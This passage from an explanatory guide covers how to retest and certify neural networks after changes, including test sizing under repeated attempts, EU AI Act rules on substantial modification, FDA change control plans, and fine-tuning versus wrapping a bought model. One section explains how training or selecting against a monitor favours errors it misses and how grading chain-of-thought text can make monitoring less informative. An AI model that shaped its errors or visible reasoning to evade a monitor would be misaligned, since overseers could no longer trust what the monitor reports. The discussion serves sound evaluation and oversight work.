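This calculation requires that developers learn only whether each version passed, and that they stop testing on this set after the first pass. As Renggli and colleagues explain, developers who continue after a failure have then seen only fails. Their next version can't depend on anything else in the test data, so the calculation has to allow for at most 20 versions.

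If they continue with the same set after a pass, the sequence of passes and fails can influence what they build next. Twenty results can form $2^{20}$ sequences, or about a million. Replacing 20 with $2^{20}$ in the formula raises the requirement to 16,851 tests. The increase is moderate because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of sequences.

If developers see the failing images, neither number is enough. They could train the network on those images until it passes, without improving it on any others. The engineer then needs fresh data for the next version, and can give the old test set to the developers for training. But fresh data alone doesn't solve the problem of repeated attempts. If up to 20 versions are each tested on new images, each test still needs 5,989 images, for a total of up to 119,780.

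### Training against a monitor

Developers can also feed a monitor's results back into training. Suppose one network makes 100 errors in 10,000 runs and the monitor catches 95 of them. Another makes 60 errors of a kind the monitor rarely recognises, and the monitor catches 20. A developer who chooses the network with fewer alarms will choose the second, which leaves 40 errors undetected instead of 5. Applying the monitor's old catch rate of 95 per cent to this network would make it look much safer than it is.

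Mathematical proofs don't have this weakness. A proof covers every input in its region, so it is just as valid when certified training is the reason it succeeds. Training could make a false proof succeed only by exploiting a bug in the verifier.

The same concern affects large language models. Many of them write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of unwanted behaviour. Training that rewards or penalises the monitored text can make monitoring less informative about the model. As of September 2026, OpenAI says it does not show the chain of thought to the automated graders that score the model's work during reinforcement learning.

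Keeping the two apart takes care in practice. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the independent AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that graders accidentally saw the chain of thought during some training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI studied the consequences and concluded that these particular incidents were not a major concern, and the reviewer mostly agreed.

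### Modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates changes to the whole AI system, so a change can have legal consequences even if it doesn't alter the weights. The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops and sells it, must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

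CERRE explains that a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. A customer or other firm that makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's obligations.

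CERRE describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer also uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds an analysis of video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification. The case is less clear if the retailer only retrains the system on the latest year's applications, or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through the supplier's own settings. When CERRE's paper appeared in June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on such cases.

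For systems that continue to learn in service, the Act requires no new assessment for changes that the provider specified and assessed in advance. Describing the expected updates broadly takes the provider more work at the start but reduces the work later.

Some of the old evidence can also remain useful after a substantial modification. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules says that manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. It is hard to argue that any aspect is unaffected when all of a network's weights have changed. A disagreement bound could support such an argument by showing how rarely the outputs differ, but it is unclear whether an assessor would accept it.

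These duties do not apply yet because an amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. The Act leaves aircraft and cars largely to their own sector rules, so aviation authorities would decide what an update to the runway network requires.

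### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices obtain approval for future changes in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that manufacturers include a plan for these changes when they apply to sell a device with AI software. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

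The plan has three parts. The first describes the specific modifications. The second sets out how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, including its methods for managing data, retraining and evaluating performance. The third assesses their benefits and risks. The guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers may propose another approach that complies with the law.

For example, a maker of software that examines skin lesions could plan to retrain its network every year on images from the same type of camera. The maker would state in advance how many new test images it will use and what result each version must achieve. The plan would not cover adapting the software to a different type of camera.

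A plan like this also reduces the temptation to repeat a test until a version passes. If the manufacturer may try up to 20 versions, it can write that number into the plan and size the test accordingly.

### Fine-tuning a bought model or wrapping it

Two firms buy the same network for classifying medical images. The supplier has shown with 95 per cent confidence that the network misclassifies fewer than 5 per cent of images like those at the firms' clinics. The first firm fine-tunes the network on local images, and the second adds a wrapper that withholds its least certain answers.

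The fine-tuned network disagrees with the original on 4 per cent of local images. If 4 per cent is also an upper bound at 95 per cent confidence, the firm can claim an error rate below 9 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. The fine-tuned network may well be better than the original, but to show this the firm has to label at least the images on which the two disagree.

The wrapper withholds some of the network's answers and leaves the rest unchanged. The firm can therefore conclude, without a new test, that wrong answers still affect fewer than 5 per cent of all images. The error rate among delivered answers could be higher, because the wrapper might withhold only correct ones. If it delivers answers for 90 per cent of images, that rate is at most $5/0.9$, or about 5.6 per cent. The firm needs labelled images to show that the actual rate is below this limit. It also needs a safe procedure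 for the 10 per cent of images left without an answer.

| | Firm that fine-tunes | Firm that wraps |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's failure-rate test | Applies only through a comparison | Still applies to the network |
| Supplier's proofs | Run again on the new weights | Still apply to the network |
| Uncertainty figures | Calibrate again | Calibrate the wrapper |
| New evidence needed | Performance of the new network | Performance of network, wrapper and fallback together |
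| Access needed | Permission and means to change the network | The network's outputs, and sometimes read access |

The legal difference is smaller than the technical one. In the EU, the first firm may become the provider of a new high-risk system if the supplier's assessment did not cover this kind of fine-tuning. The second firm isn't automatically exempt. CERRE lists new output filters and different safety thresholds among the changes that can alter a system's risks. A firm can also become a provider without technically changing what it bought, for example by using a general-purpose chatbot to build a tool that ranks job applicants. In the United States, the supplier's change control plan would help either firm only with changes the plan describes.

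If the supplier releases a better network, the second firm can install it, run it on the existing calibration images, adjust the wrapper and test the combination again. The first firm has to either repeat its fine-tuning on the new network and collect evidence for the fine-tuned version, or keep an older version that the supplier may eventually stop supporting.
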